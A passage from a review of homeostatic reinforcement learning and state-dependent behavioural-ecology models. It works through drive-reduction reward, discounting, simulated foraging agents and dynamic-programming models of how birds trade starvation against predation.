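The main result concerns an agent that discounts the future, so that a reward one step away counts for a fraction g of an immediate one, a reward two steps away for g², and so on. Let D₀ be its drive now, D₁ its drive after the next action, and D₂ its drive after the one after that. Its total discounted reward is:

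(D₀ − D₁) + g(D₁ − D₂) + g²(D₂ − D₃) + …

D₁ appears twice in this sum, once with a factor of −1 and once with a factor of g, so together the two terms contribute −(1 − g)D₁. The two terms with D₂ contribute −(1 − g)gD₂, and the pattern continues:

total reward = D₀ − (1 − g)(D₁ + gD₂ + g²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, its drive at the start. If g is below 1, then 1 − g is positive, so the agent can increase its total reward only by making the bracket, the discounted sum of future drive, smaller. Maximising discounted reward is therefore equivalent to minimising discounted deviation from the agent's set points.

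Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point, where drive is zero and leaves no remainder. The result also holds for a path that never ends if drive stays bounded, because discounting shrinks the remainder to zero. If the path ends anywhere else, the total includes a further penalty for the drive at the end.

Suppose an animal's drive is 4 and two routes lead to its set point. Its drive goes from 4 to 1 to 0 on the first route and from 4 to 9 to 0 on the second. With a discount factor of g = 0.9, the first route yields a total reward of 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 and the second yields −5 + 0.9 × 9 = 3.1, so the animal takes the first. With g = 1, both routes yield 4 because the intermediate drives cancel out, leaving only the difference between the first and the last. An agent that does not discount is therefore indifferent between a gentle route and one that nearly kills it.

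Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal must discount future rewards if reward-seeking is to keep its body stable, and they offer this as a reason why animals discount. Their argument depends on defining reward as a change in drive. If an agent instead received a penalty equal to its drive at every step, its total penalty would be 1 on the first route and 9 on the second, and it would choose correctly without discounting. The argument therefore applies to brains that treat a reduction in drive as reward, and separate evidence would be needed to show that animals discount for this reason.

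They also state that their conclusion holds for any form of discounting, including hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and slowly later. The need for some discounting carries over to the hyperbolic case, but the exact equivalence does not. If rewards at successive steps count for 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, then D₁ has a weight of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 in the total and D₂ has a weight of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Maximising reward therefore gives the first deviation three times the weight of the second, while the discounted sum of deviations would give it only twice the weight. The two objectives can then favour different routes.

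The equivalence shows that maximising a single number can balance several needs over a whole sequence of actions, and not only in one choice at a time. But it is algebraic and holds whatever D measures. If D were the distance to a particular tree, an agent with this reward would minimise its discounted distance to the tree. If H* included a lethal body temperature, the agent would seek that temperature. The equivalence therefore doesn't show that animals pursue this kind of reward or minimise deviation.

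Some physiologists, such as Romanovsky, doubt that the body contains set points. Keramati and Gutkin answer that a system of balancing loops can be described by an energy function whose lowest point is where the system settles, and that this function can serve as D. This is reasonable as a description of the body. But in their model the brain must calculate how much D has fallen in order to learn, which it can't do if the energy function is only a theorist's description.

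A similar caution applies to their proposal that drive is the same as surprise in the free energy principle, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability of finding an organism in a given state. They get this match by assuming that the probability of each state is proportional to e^(−D), where D is the drive. A theorist can turn almost any drive function into probabilities this way, so the match is close to a definition. It would be an empirical finding if someone measured how often healthy animals occupy each state and the frequencies matched those predicted by a drive function estimated from the animals' choices.

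Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their model leaves much out. They regard m, n and H* as products of evolution, and they accept that survival may be a means to reproduction, which would explain why parents sometimes sacrifice themselves. Their theory covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated variable, so it does not yet cover company or novelty. Later work has tried to extend it. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, a 2025 paper, applies the same kind of reward to simulated agents that can sense a partner's bodily state as well as their own. The review by Yoshida and colleagues reports Juechems and Summerfield's suggestion that people set financial goals that work as set points. These extensions cover more behaviour but make the model harder to test. Blood glucose has a set point that a physiologist can look for, but if any goal a person adopts counts as a set point,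 the model can fit whatever the person does.

### How the shape of drive affects what is worth doing

The exponents affect which choices the model predicts. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive of an animal with one unmet need is the square of the deficit. Food that cuts hunger from 2 to 1 reduces drive from 4 to 1, a reward of 3. If the animal also has a thirst of 2, the same food reduces drive from √(16 + 16), which is about 5.7, to √(1 + 16), which is about 4.1. The reward is now only about 1.5, although the food reduces hunger by the same amount. If the effort of getting the food subtracts 2 from the reward, the model predicts that the animal will get the food when it is only hungry but rest when it is also thirsty.

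Keramati and Gutkin connect this effect with experiments in which one need suppresses another. A shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. The second case fits awkwardly because the formula would require sex to have its own set point. The effect also depends on the root in the formula. With the plain sum of squares (n = 2, m = 1), food that cuts hunger from 2 to 1 gives a reward of 3 however thirsty the animal is. Straight-line distance does produce the effect. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) shows this by calculating how reward changes with each need.

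Some evidence from the brain suggests that a cue's value depends on the need it relates to. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain are thought to signal the difference between received and expected reward. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) recorded how these neurons responded to cues for food and water. When they stimulated neurons that promote hunger, the responses to food cues grew but the responses to water cues did not. This supports the idea that the reward signal is tied to particular needs. It is weaker support for the idea that one need suppresses another, which would require the responses to water cues to shrink.

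The drive function also determines how reward varies with meal size. The table shows this for an animal with a food deficit of 4 and no other need.

| Food eaten | Distance from set point afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 below | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 below | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 below | 1 | 15 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 5 | 1 above | 1 | 15 |

More food is better up to the set point, but each unit adds less than the one before, and at a starting deficit of 4, a fifth unit does harm. The first unit is worth more when the deficit is larger, 7 at a deficit of 4 and only 3 at a deficit of 2. These patterns require n to be larger than m. If the two are equal, as in straight-line distance, an animal with a single need values each unit of food equally until it reaches the set point.

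Several older models multiply the size of a reward by the level of deprivation. Keramati and Gutkin show that this is a linear approximation to their own formula. For the animal in the table, the approximation gives a one-unit meal a value of 8, close to the 7 given by the full formula. For a meal of 8 units it gives 64, whereas the full formula gives 0, because the animal ends as far above its set point as it began below. Large meals could therefore distinguish between the two models, provided the animal can't leave some of the food.

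Because each unit adds less reward than the last, the model implies risk aversion, as the squared-deviation utility function did. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could stay in either of two compartments. Both supplied on average exactly the energy it used, but the supply in one varied more, and the agent learned to prefer the steadier one. With this drive function, the agent has the same preference at every level of hunger, so hungry animals that choose the more variable option would count against it.

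### Rewards based on an estimate

An animal can't wait for digestion before it learns whether a meal was worth having. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that it calculates reward from the taste, smell and feel of what it swallows. They write K̂ ("K-hat") for this sensory estimate of the true effect K:

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The body still changes by K. This is the model's version of a sensory proxy, and it lets the model predict exactly what happens when the proxy does not match the need.

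Suppose the food deficit is 4 and drive is its square. Saccharin tastes like food but contains no energy, so suppose the animal estimates from the taste that it will reduce the deficit by 3, when the true reduction is 0. The animal gets a reward of 16 − 1 = 15 and remains as hungry as before. Suppose instead that an experimenter infuses food that the animal never tastes, so that the estimate is 0 and the true reduction is 3. The deficit falls to 1 and drive falls from 16 to 1, but the reward is zero, so the animal does not learn to seek the infusion. Keramati and Gutkin use the formula to explain experiments with saccharin and with water delivered to the mouth or the stomach. Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, and Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent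 Dopamine Responding*, model the appetite for salt in a related way.

The saccharin case also shows that the equivalence between reward and balance depends on the estimate. If the deficit stays at 4 and nothing corrects the estimate, every further mouthful adds another 15 to the reward. With g = 0.9 the total comes to 150, whereas an animal that starts with a drive of 16 could never get more than 16 from real food. The terms no longer cancel, because the animal keeps being rewarded for removing a deficit that is still there, and it would starve while maximising its reward. Keramati and Gutkin allow the estimate to change with experience, which would prevent this.

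They say that avoiding such failures requires K̂ to be an unbiased estimate of K, meaning that it is right on average. The review by Yoshida and colleagues repeats the assumption, describing taste as an unbiased predictor of a food's effect on the body. But being right on average is not enough. Suppose a food provides either 0 or 6 units with equal chance, and the animal can tell only the average, 3, from its taste. At a deficit of 4, the animal predicts a reward of 15. Half the time, the food does nothing and drive does not fall. The other half, the food takes the animal 2 units past its set point, and drive falls from 16 to 4, a reduction of 12. The true average reward is therefore 6, not the predicted 15.

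The difference of 9 between the predicted reward of 15 and the true reward of 6 is the variance of the food's effect, which counts toward average squared drive but is missing from an estimate of the average effect. This error can change what the animal chooses. Suppose another food always provides 2 units and its taste indicates this correctly, so its predicted and true rewards are both 12. The animal picks the variable food because its predicted reward is higher, even though its true reward is lower.

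The animal has to predict the fall in drive correctly, but it can do so with a biased estimate of how much the food contains. If the taste of the variable food led it to expect about 0.84 units, far below the true average, the predicted reward would be 16 − 3.16², or about 6, which is correct. An animal could make the correct prediction by learning about variability or by treating variable foods as though they contained less.

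Keramati and Gutkin assume that the animal knows its own state, and suggest relaxing this assumption in future work. *Homeostasis after injury* models a related problem, in which the animal receives only noisy signals from its body and has to infer its condition from them. With squared drive, uncertainty about the deficit does not change the expected immediate reward. If the deficit is equally likely to be 2 or 6 and a food always provides 2 units, the reward is 4 or 20, with an average of 12. An animal that assumed the average deficit of 4 would also predict 12. But it would still gain from finding out which deficit it had, because the right meal size is 2 units in one case and 6 in the other.

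The model also simplifies by assuming that the body moves from H to H + K in one step. If H were the concentration of the blood, an agent would drink for longer than the mice of Zimmerman and colleagues did, so for thirst H has to represent something like the brain's forecast of that concentration. In Keramati and Gutkin's account, taste determines how rewarding water is, and only the water that reaches the body determines when the animal has had enough. The mice's early stopping weakens this sharp division, because it suggests that signals from the mouth contribute to both.

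To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, to the reward from very palatable food. They simulated agents that started 50 units below their set point. Agents with ordinary food settled at the set point, while agents with palatable food of the same energy content settled above it and ate more in total. This happens because, with squared drive, adding T is equivalent to raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the number of units a portion provides. For example, a bonus of 4 on a 2-unit portion raises it by 1. Adding T is also equivalent to making the animal underestimate its bodily state by the same amount. A person who overeats for any of these three reasons would make the same choices in the model, so telling the reasons apart requires evidence from inside the body. The bonus is an assumption, so the simulation can't show that palatable food actually adds one.

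### Simulated animals that look ahead

Keramati and Gutkin begin their answer to the oldest objection to Hull with an experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham, who gave rats a distinctive cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to produce heat in advance.

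In the simulation, an agent saw a cue and either began a warming response or did nothing. An hour later, alcohol lowered its temperature regardless of its choice. Keramati and Gutkin defined the reward of each choice as the discounted sum of all changes in drive over the next 24 hours. On average across 500 agents, the agents chose warming more often as training went on, and the temperature disturbance shrank. When Keramati and Gutkin left out the alcohol, warming pushed the temperature above the set point, as it had in the rats.

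This behaviour depends on the value of g. Suppose an animal at its set point knows that a chill will lower its temperature by 4 units and that it will then recover. If it does nothing, its drive runs through 0, 0, 16 and 0. If it first warms itself by 2 units, its drive runs through 0, 4, 4 and 0. With g = 0.9, warming is better because its total reward is −0.76, compared with −1.44 for doing nothing. An animal with g = 0, which cares only about the next step, would not warm itself because the immediate reward for warming is negative. An animal with g = 1 would have no preference, since both sequences begin and end at zero.

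The simulation shows that the learning rule can produce anticipation if a suitable response is available. It is modest evidence about rats, because the agent had only two options and one of them was correct. A more distinctive prediction is that animals can learn arbitrary anticipatory actions, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue predicts cold. Keramati and Gutkin contrast this with the theory of allostasis, which they read as explaining anticipation by reflexes.

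An animal that looks ahead can also benefit from letting one variable drift to correct another. The review by Yoshida and colleagues gives fever as an example. Suppose an infection counts as a deviation of 4 and would last for three periods, adding 16 to the total in each, or 48 overall. A fever of 3 units in the first period raises that period's drive to 16 + 9 = 25. If the fever reduces the infection to 1 in the second period and 0 in the third, and the temperature returns to normal after the first, the total is only 26. An animal minimising this total would therefore run a fever on purpose, even with a fixed temperature set point. Another explanation of fever is that infection moves the set point, and an observer could not tell which explanation is right from the animal's shivering alone.

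An animal that learns from experience can't discover that a state is lethal by visiting it. Keramati and Gutkin addressed this problem in a further simulation, in which agents had a single bodily variable with a set point of 0 and a starting value of 30. Each action moved the variable one unit up or down, and the agents didn't know at first which direction was better. One agent made a million moves and never went further than 40 from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that each made 1,500 moves, the largest deviation was 61, and the average converged on the set point. The agents avoided more extreme deviations because a long run of outward steps is unlikely by chance, and after each step back an agent is less inclined to repeat a move that it has already found punishing.

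Whether this caution would protect a real animal depends on which states are fatal. Each step outward takes an inexperienced agent into a state it has never visited, where it is equally likely to move in either direction. The chance of ten outward steps in a row is 1 in 1,024, so about a hundred of the 100,000 agents would go from 30 to 40 in their first ten moves. If 40 were fatal, they would have died before learning anything. The result also held when Keramati and Gutkin set the discount factor to 0 or to 1, although their theory implies that an agent with no discounting has no reason to prefer safe routes. The learners' caution therefore can't be evidence for the theorem.

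Another simulation predicts behaviour that could distinguish this learner from a thermostat. The agent pressed a lever for a 1-gram portion in the first hour and a 0.125-gram portion in the second. A simple thermostat-like controller, which acts whenever the variable falls below its limit, switches from a low steady rate of pressing to a high one. The learner still expects a large portion, so it waits for its usual interval, then presses in a burst to make up the shortfall before settling at a new steady rate. An experimenter could look for this burst without measuring anything inside the animal.

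### Simulated animals that forage

In the 2014 model, the body stays the same when the animal does nothing, so an animal that reached its set point could rest there forever. Laurencon and colleagues changed this by letting the body change continuously, so that an idle animal drifts away from its set point. They also objected that discounting in the original model depends on the number of actions rather than the time elapsed, so it makes no difference whether a second or an hour passes between actions.

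The central result survives in continuous time. If reward is the rate at which drive falls, then:

V = d + ln(g) J

Here V is the discounted future reward, d is the present drive, and J is the discounted future drive. Because ln g is negative when g is between 0 and 1, a larger V means a smaller J. The animal never has to reach its set point for the formula to apply, which suits a body that is always using up resources.

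Laurencon and colleagues then placed an agent in a closed area with several resources at fixed points. It could walk, run, turn, eat and sleep, and fatigue limited what it could do. The agent used neural networks, which are adjustable mathematical functions, to learn how its body responded to its actions and how much future deviation to expect in each place. The researchers supplied the drive function, so the agent did not have to learn it. After training, the agent expected the least deviation near whichever resource it lacked.

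In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) reported a simpler version with two resources, whose set points were 1 and 2. Early in training, the amounts of both resources in the agent's body fell to zero and then below zero, which is impossible for a real substance. The agent survived this period only because the simulation did not include death. After 6,000 steps it was beginning to hold the first resource near its set point, by 8,000 steps it was approaching the set point of the second, and by 14,000 steps its behaviour had levelled off.

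*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) describes the most detailed simulation. The simulated animal had four legs and eight joints, and a neural network set the force at each joint every twentieth of a second. It lived in a walled arena with ten red and ten blue balls of food. Red balls supplied one nutrient and blue balls another. The set point for each nutrient was 0, and the animal died if either level went above 1 or below −1. In the basic version, eating a ball added 0.1 to the level of its nutrient, which the body used up in about 33 seconds. The reward was the reduction in squared distance from the set point, minus small penalties for effort and for tilting the body. With this reward, the animal learned to walk, find food and balance its diet over as many as 150 million time steps, or about 87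 days of simulated time.

Yoshida and colleagues then tested the trained animals with a method biologists use on real ones. When every available food has the same unbalanced mixture of two nutrients, an animal can't reach its target for both and has to compromise. Biologists describe three rules for when it may stop eating: when its total intake is as close as possible to the target, when its surplus of one nutrient equals its shortage of the other, or when it has enough of one nutrient regardless of the other. Yoshida and colleagues reproduced all three, using the same reward but a different metabolism for each. They ran 20 sessions with each mixture they tested, and each session lasted 8,000 steps, long enough for an animal that ate nothing to starve.

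These rules resulted mostly from how the metabolism was simulated. For the equal-distance rule, the body automatically converted any surplus of one nutrient into whatever it lacked of the other. Only the sum of the two then matters, and an animal that eats the right sum has a surplus of one equal to its shortage of the other. For the rule that ignores one nutrient, the simulated body held that nutrient constant, so the animal had no reason to regulate it. The simulation shows that one reward can produce several patterns of eating, and that a simulated animal can learn them by controlling its individual joints.

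Yoshida and colleagues also produced one of the patterns in another way. They kept the basic metabolism and increased the weight of the blue nutrient in the drive function from equal to that of the red to 16 times as much. As the weight increased, the animals moved from the closest-distance rule toward the rule that ignores red. An observer could not tell from a real animal's diet whether it ignored a nutrient because its body had no need to regulate that nutrient or because its brain gave the need little weight.

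The results may look tidier than they should, because the averages include only animals that survived the full session. Animals that died because they balanced their diet badly did not affect them. The tests that varied the weights also left out mixtures with too few survivors.

Under the closest-distance metabolism, animals took in too much of the red nutrient when the test food was mostly red. The authors suggest that this happened because animals short of the blue nutrient kept collecting blue balls, as they had learned to in training, even though every ball in the test had the same contents regardless of colour. Colour had become a sensory proxy for nutrients, and the animals could not correct it because the authors had switched off learning during the test.

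All these agents learn from one total drive. Dulberg and colleagues (2023), as described in the review by Yoshida and colleagues, instead built an agent from several independent learners, each responsible for a single need. The learners compete to decide the next action, and the design improved efficiency in complex environments. Success at keeping a body in balance is therefore poor evidence that an animal calculates one overall drive. Whether the modular agent chooses by a single quantity depends on how the learners compete. If the agent adds up each learner's estimate of an action's value, it still chooses by one total. If the learner with the greatest need decides alone, the others have no influence on that choice, even when another action would have served several needs at once.

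## Models that derive a defended body state from maximising offspring

Keramati and Gutkin took an animal's set points as given and left their explanation to evolution. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour affects survival and breeding, have models that derive the target states instead of assuming them. The modeller treats the number of offspring as the only quantity to maximise, specifies how food, cold and predators affect the body, and calculates which bodily states the animal should try to reach.

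Many models of foraging assume that animals maximise the rate at which they gain energy. Such models give no way to compare the energy in a meal with the risk of being killed by a hawk, because the two have no obvious common unit. In 1986 John McNamara and Alasdair Houston, and almost simultaneously Marc Mangel and Colin Clark, proposed state-dependent models that measure both by their effect on future offspring. In *Ectotherms in Changing Environments. A State Variable Approach*, a summary of a book in progress, Mangel recalls the problem as "the crisis of the common currency" and credits these models with resolving it.

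### Reproductive value

McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, describe an animal by its state, x, which can include anything that affects its prospects, such as its fat, its temperature or the number of young in its nest. In the simplest case, its reproductive value V(x, t) is the expected number of surviving offspring it will produce from time t onwards. If it takes action u now, that number is:

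H(x, t; u) = B(x, t; u) + E[V(next state, t + 1)]

B is the number of offspring the animal produces in the current period. The second term is the expected value of the state the action leads to, with death counted as zero. The best action has the highest H, and V(x, t) is that value of H.

Houston and McNamara (1988) point out in *A framework for the functional analysis of behaviour* that eating or hiding produces no offspring by itself but can still contribute to later reproduction by changing the animal's state.

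The value of an animal's fat in the morning depends on what the animal will do in the afternoon. Dynamic programming, a standard optimisation method, handles this dependence by working backwards in time. The modeller assigns a value to each state at some final time, finds the best action in the period just before it, and uses the resulting values to find the best action in the period before that.

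### A bird before a winter night

Suppose a small bird survives the night if its reserves are at least 3 units at dusk, and starves otherwise. During each period of the day it can either rest, which is safe and leaves its reserves unchanged, or forage. Foraging carries a 2 per cent risk of death, and a bird that survives it gains 1 unit with probability 0.6. If all birds that survive the night have the same expected number of young, that number multiplies every reproductive value equally, so it can be set at 1. A bird's reproductive value is then its probability of surviving until morning.

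With one period left, a bird with 2 units will starve if it rests. If it forages, its chance of surviving is 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.588. A bird with 3 units has a chance of 1 if it rests and 0.98 if it forages, so it rests. A bird with 1 unit can't reach 3 in time, so its chance is 0 whatever it does.

With two periods left, a bird with 2 units that rests will be in the position just described, worth 0.588. If it forages, it may succeed at once or get a second try:

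0.98 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.588) ≈ 0.82

The table gives the values for a bird that always takes the best action.

| Reserves | At dusk | One period left | Two periods left | Three periods left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.588 | 0.818 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.346 | 0.617 |

The bird forages when it has less than 3 units of fat and rests at 3. If it lost a unit at 3, it would forage to replace it, so it appears to defend a set point. The number 3 comes from the length of the night, and the calculation contains no reward for being at that level. The defence is one-sided. A bird with 4 units rests and keeps the surplus, because nothing in this example makes extra fat harmful.

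The values also measure how urgent a shortage is. *An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain during dieting* defines the strength of an animal's urge to gain fat as the extra risk of death at which it would be indifferent between staying as it is and gaining a given amount. For one unit of food this is:

risk worth taking = 1 − V(x, t) / V(x + 1, t)

A bird with 2 units should accept a risk of up to 9 per cent for a guaranteed unit of food when three periods remain, 18 per cent when two remain and 41 per cent when one remains, even though its body is in the same state each time. In the drive model, the reward for a unit of food depends only on the state of the body, unless the modeller makes the set point change with the time of day.

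### Why the defended level moves

Suppose that one night in ten is cold enough to require 4 units, and the bird can't tell which. Reserves of 3 at dusk are worth 0.9 and reserves of 4 are worth 1. With one period left and 3 units in store, resting gives 0.9 and foraging gives 0.98 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9), or about 0.94. The bird therefore forages, and its apparent set point moves from 3 to 4. If hawks become common enough to raise the risk of foraging from 2 to 10 per cent, foraging gives about 0.86, so the defended level goes back to 3. The rise to 4 is an example of allostasis, because the bird fattens in advance for a cold night that has a one in ten chance of coming.

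Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016), in *Fatness and fitness*, derived a two-sided set point. Their model animal uses energy in every period, finds food by chance and starves if its reserves reach zero. Fat also slows it down, so predators are three times as likely to kill it when its reserves are full as when they are empty. With one set of parameter values, the strategy that minimised deaths was to forage at 19 units of reserves or below and to rest above that, burning off the surplus.

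The best threshold lies where one more unit of fat would cause as many deaths from predators as it would prevent from starvation. Total deaths from the two causes need not be equal, and in the model predators caused most of them. The risk of starvation still shaped the strategy, because it would have risen very quickly if the threshold had been lower. The risk from predators rose only slowly with more fat, so a threshold that was too high was much less harmful than one that was too low by the same amount. Selection would therefore favour animals that defend the lower side of a set point more strongly than the upper side.

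When Higginson and colleagues made switching between foraging and resting dangerous in their model, the single threshold split into two. The animal began to forage when its reserves fell to the lower threshold and continued until they reached the upper one. Both ends of this defended range moved down when predators became more common. The model describes people less convincingly, because its animals all follow the same strategy and differ in fat only through recent luck, while people tend to keep fairly steady weights that differ from one person to the next.

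McNamara and colleagues note that small birds in winter keep their fat below the maximum they could store, which is evidence that carrying fat has drawbacks for real birds. If danger did not increase with reserves, the strategy with the best long-term survival would leave some birds at every level of fat, including the maximum. McNamara and Houston identified two likely drawbacks in *The value of fat reserves and the tradeoff between starvation and predation*. A heavy bird uses more energy in flight and so has to feed for longer in the open, and it is also worse at escaping predators.

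Death rates alone can mislead an observer about such trade-offs. Suppose birds divide their time between a safe place with little food and a dangerous place with plenty. If food in the safe place increases slightly, the birds should spend more time there. Predators then kill fewer birds, but the birds may eat less overall, so more starve. McNamara and colleagues use this case to show that more food can increase starvation even when every bird behaves optimally.

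The same method can model body temperature as something an animal lowers when doing so improves its chance of survival. Tits weighing 10 to 13 grams have a daytime temperature of 41 to 43°C in winter, and some let it fall to 35°C or lower at night. Brodin, Nilsson and Nord (2017), in *Adaptive temperature regulation in the little bird in winter*, modelled a bird that decides every five minutes of a 100-day winter whether to forage hard, forage cautiously, rest, cool down, warm up or stay cool. Being cold saves the bird energy, but it makes the bird more vulnerable to predators and can mean using energy to warm up again. The model counts a low temperature as a loss only if it reduces the bird's chance of reaching spring, whereas a drive model would count every degree below the set point as a loss.

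Working backwards raises the worry that the answer depends on what the modeller assumed about the final day. McNamara and colleagues show that over a long winter it hardly does. When many periods remain, k of them, reproductive value is approximately:

V(x) ≈ C λᵏ v(x)

Here λ is the long-run probability of surviving one more period, v(x) is the relative value of having reserves x, and C is the only part that depends on the final reward. Since C and λᵏ multiply the value of every state equally, they don't affect which action is best. If each period is a whole day, the best daily routine is nearly the same throughout midwinter. An animal that maximises survival should therefore have a stable set point, as long as conditions stay the same.

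### The cost of a mistake

The calculation also shows how much the animal loses by doing the wrong thing. The canonical cost of an action is the difference between the best available value and the value of that action:

c(x, t; u) = V(x, t) − H(x, t; u)

With one period left, the bird with 3 units loses 0.02 by foraging, and the bird with 2 units loses 0.588 by resting. Selection should be much better at removing the second mistake. Houston and McNamara note that the size of such losses shows how robust a model's predictions are, because a modeller can't expect animals to avoid errors that hardly affect their reproduction.

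The costs of successive mistakes add up exactly when each is weighted by the probability of making it. Suppose a bird with 2 units and two periods left forages both times, even if it reaches 3 units on the first attempt. Foraging again is a mistake only if the first attempt succeeds, which has a probability of 0.588. The expected cost is 0.588 × 0.02, or about 0.012, and the bird's chance of survival falls from 0.818 to 0.807. Maximising survival is therefore the same as minimising the expected sum of canonical costs, so a model of costs need not conflict with a model of fitness.

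Because these losses are in units of offspring, the modeller can compare needs that have nothing physical in common. If putting off a meal lowers expected offspring by 0.05 and putting off a drink lowers it by 0.08, the animal should drink first. There may be no simpler scale. Houston and McNamara (2014), in *Foraging currencies, metabolism and behavioural routines*, modelled a forager whose condition could suffer from hard work. When condition mattered, no simple currency described the best behaviour, although the animal was still maximising reproductive value.

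An animal's behaviour doesn't reveal that it is maximising this quantity. Its choice in a given state at a given time depends only on how it ranks the available actions, so any cost function that gives the same ranking predicts the same behaviour. A second bird, indifferent to survival, might instead minimise the square of its shortfall from 3 units at dusk, plus a penalty of 0.1 for each period of foraging. In the example, this bird makes the same choice as the survival maximiser wherever the choice affects survival. It differs only when the survival maximiser will die whatever it does and so has no preference.

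Every behaviour is optimal for some function, so *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*, a paper on human movement, concludes that it is more useful to ask which costs best explain the data than whether behaviour is optimal. Applying this to the two birds means finding a choice they would make differently.

### When an animal should gamble

The bird faces such a choice when food is variable. Suppose that, in the last period before dusk, it can visit either a steady source that always gives 1 unit or a variable source that gives 0 or 2 units with equal probability. Both give 1 unit on average, and neither is dangerous.

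| Reserves | Source | Chance of surviving | Average squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steady | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Variable | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Steady | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Variable | 0.5 | 2 |

With 2 units in store, both birds choose the steady source. With 1 unit, the survival maximiser gambles because it would certainly starve on the steady source. The bird that minimises its squared shortfall still chooses the steady source.

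The general reason is Jensen's inequality. If each extra unit of food adds less value than the one before, the value function is concave, and a variable amount of food is worth less on average than a guaranteed amount equal to its mean. The opposite is true if the function is convex, meaning that each unit adds more than the last. The drive model, with exponents that give diminishing returns, is concave from an empty body to the set point, so it predicts caution throughout the deficit. For the bird, food that leaves it short of 3 adds no value, and the unit that brings it to 3 adds all of it. If the length of the night is uncertain, that jump becomes an S-shaped curve, convex well below the usual requirement and concave above it.

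David Stephens derived a rule for a whole day's foraging in 1981. Let x be the bird's reserves at dawn, x* the amount it needs at dusk, and T the number of periods. If a source gives γ units per period on average, with standard deviation σ, the chance of surviving is approximately:

P = Φ[(x + γT − x*) / (σ√T)]

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. When the average day would leave the bird short, that number is negative, and a larger σ, the standard deviation of the day's total, brings it closer to zero and raises the chance of survival. A bird that expects to finish 5 units short has a 16 per cent chance of surviving if σ is 5 and a 31 per cent chance if σ is 10. If it expects to finish 5 units over, the chances are 84 and 69 per cent, so it should take the steadier source.

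Stephens assumed that the bird stayed with one source all day. McNamara let it choose again whenever its reserves changed and found the same dividing line when the two sources had equal means. But being able to switch makes the more variable source less risky, because a bird that does well there can move to the steadier source and be less likely to lose its gains. A bird that starts exactly on the line has a 50 per cent chance of surviving under Stephens's assumptions. If it can switch, its chance is σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂), where σ₂ belongs to the more variable source, or two-thirds if that source is twice as variable.

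The distinctive prediction is therefore that an animal will switch from caution to gambling at a point that depends on both its reserves and the time until dusk. This prediction requires a threshold and a deadline. McNamara and colleagues stress that other ecological assumptions lead to other predictions, and they acknowledge that the experiments they knew of did not support the switch. A hungry animal that avoids risk is evidence against the threshold model, but it could still be maximising offspring if its reproductive value is concave.

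### What selection favours and what the animal computes

The bird doesn't have to do any of these calculations. In the first example, the rule "forage below 3, otherwise rest" gives the best result at every hour, so a bird with a fixed set point and no concept of probability would do as well as one that worked backwards from dusk. The animal could carry out the strategy using a set point that selection kept because it helped the animal survive.

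In a realistic model, the full strategy is far too large for an animal to store. Brodin and colleagues divide fat into 100 steps and cooling into 20, with two kinds of weather and nearly 29,000 periods, which makes more than 100 million combinations. *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* (2019) argues that fixed tables of responses become unworkable in natural environments, and that models of this kind usually do not specify how animals carry out the rules. However, simple methods can come close to the optimum. According to *Trust your gut*, low reserves are a sign that food has been scarce, and a forager that treats its bodily state as information about its surroundings does almost as well as one that learns about them by optimal statistical reasoning.

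A common currency in the model is therefore not evidence that the brain uses one. A biologist needs the currency to work out which rule leaves the most offspring, but the animal only has to follow that rule. The philosopher Spurrett quotes McNamara and Houston's statement that evolutionary explanations have to find a common currency for costs and benefits. He observes that this looks similar enough to the claim that an animal must represent different resources on a single dimension to be mistaken for a version of the same argument.

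Showing that selection could favour some mechanism is also weaker than showing that it did. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston explained certain departures from rational choice with a mechanism that could evolve. *A Comment on "The Ecological Rationality of State-Dependent Valuation"* (2016) offers much simpler strategies that would explain the same departures. It argues that we can conclude selection would produce the original mechanism only if that mechanism is better than these strategies in some respect. Selection does not always maximise fitness either, since under some genetic systems it can lower a population's average fitness. The models describe where evolution should end up if the environment stays much the same and the necessary heritable variation exists.

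Different mechanisms can be told apart when conditions change. Houston, McNamara and Steer point out in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* that several rules may perform well where they evolved but differ in a new environment such as a laboratory. If the nights began to require 4 units, a bird with a fixed set point of 3 would starve, while a bird that could estimate the new requirement would store more. A bird that used day length as its cue would store more if the nights became longer, but not if they only became colder.

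## Models of why selection gives animals goals other than offspring

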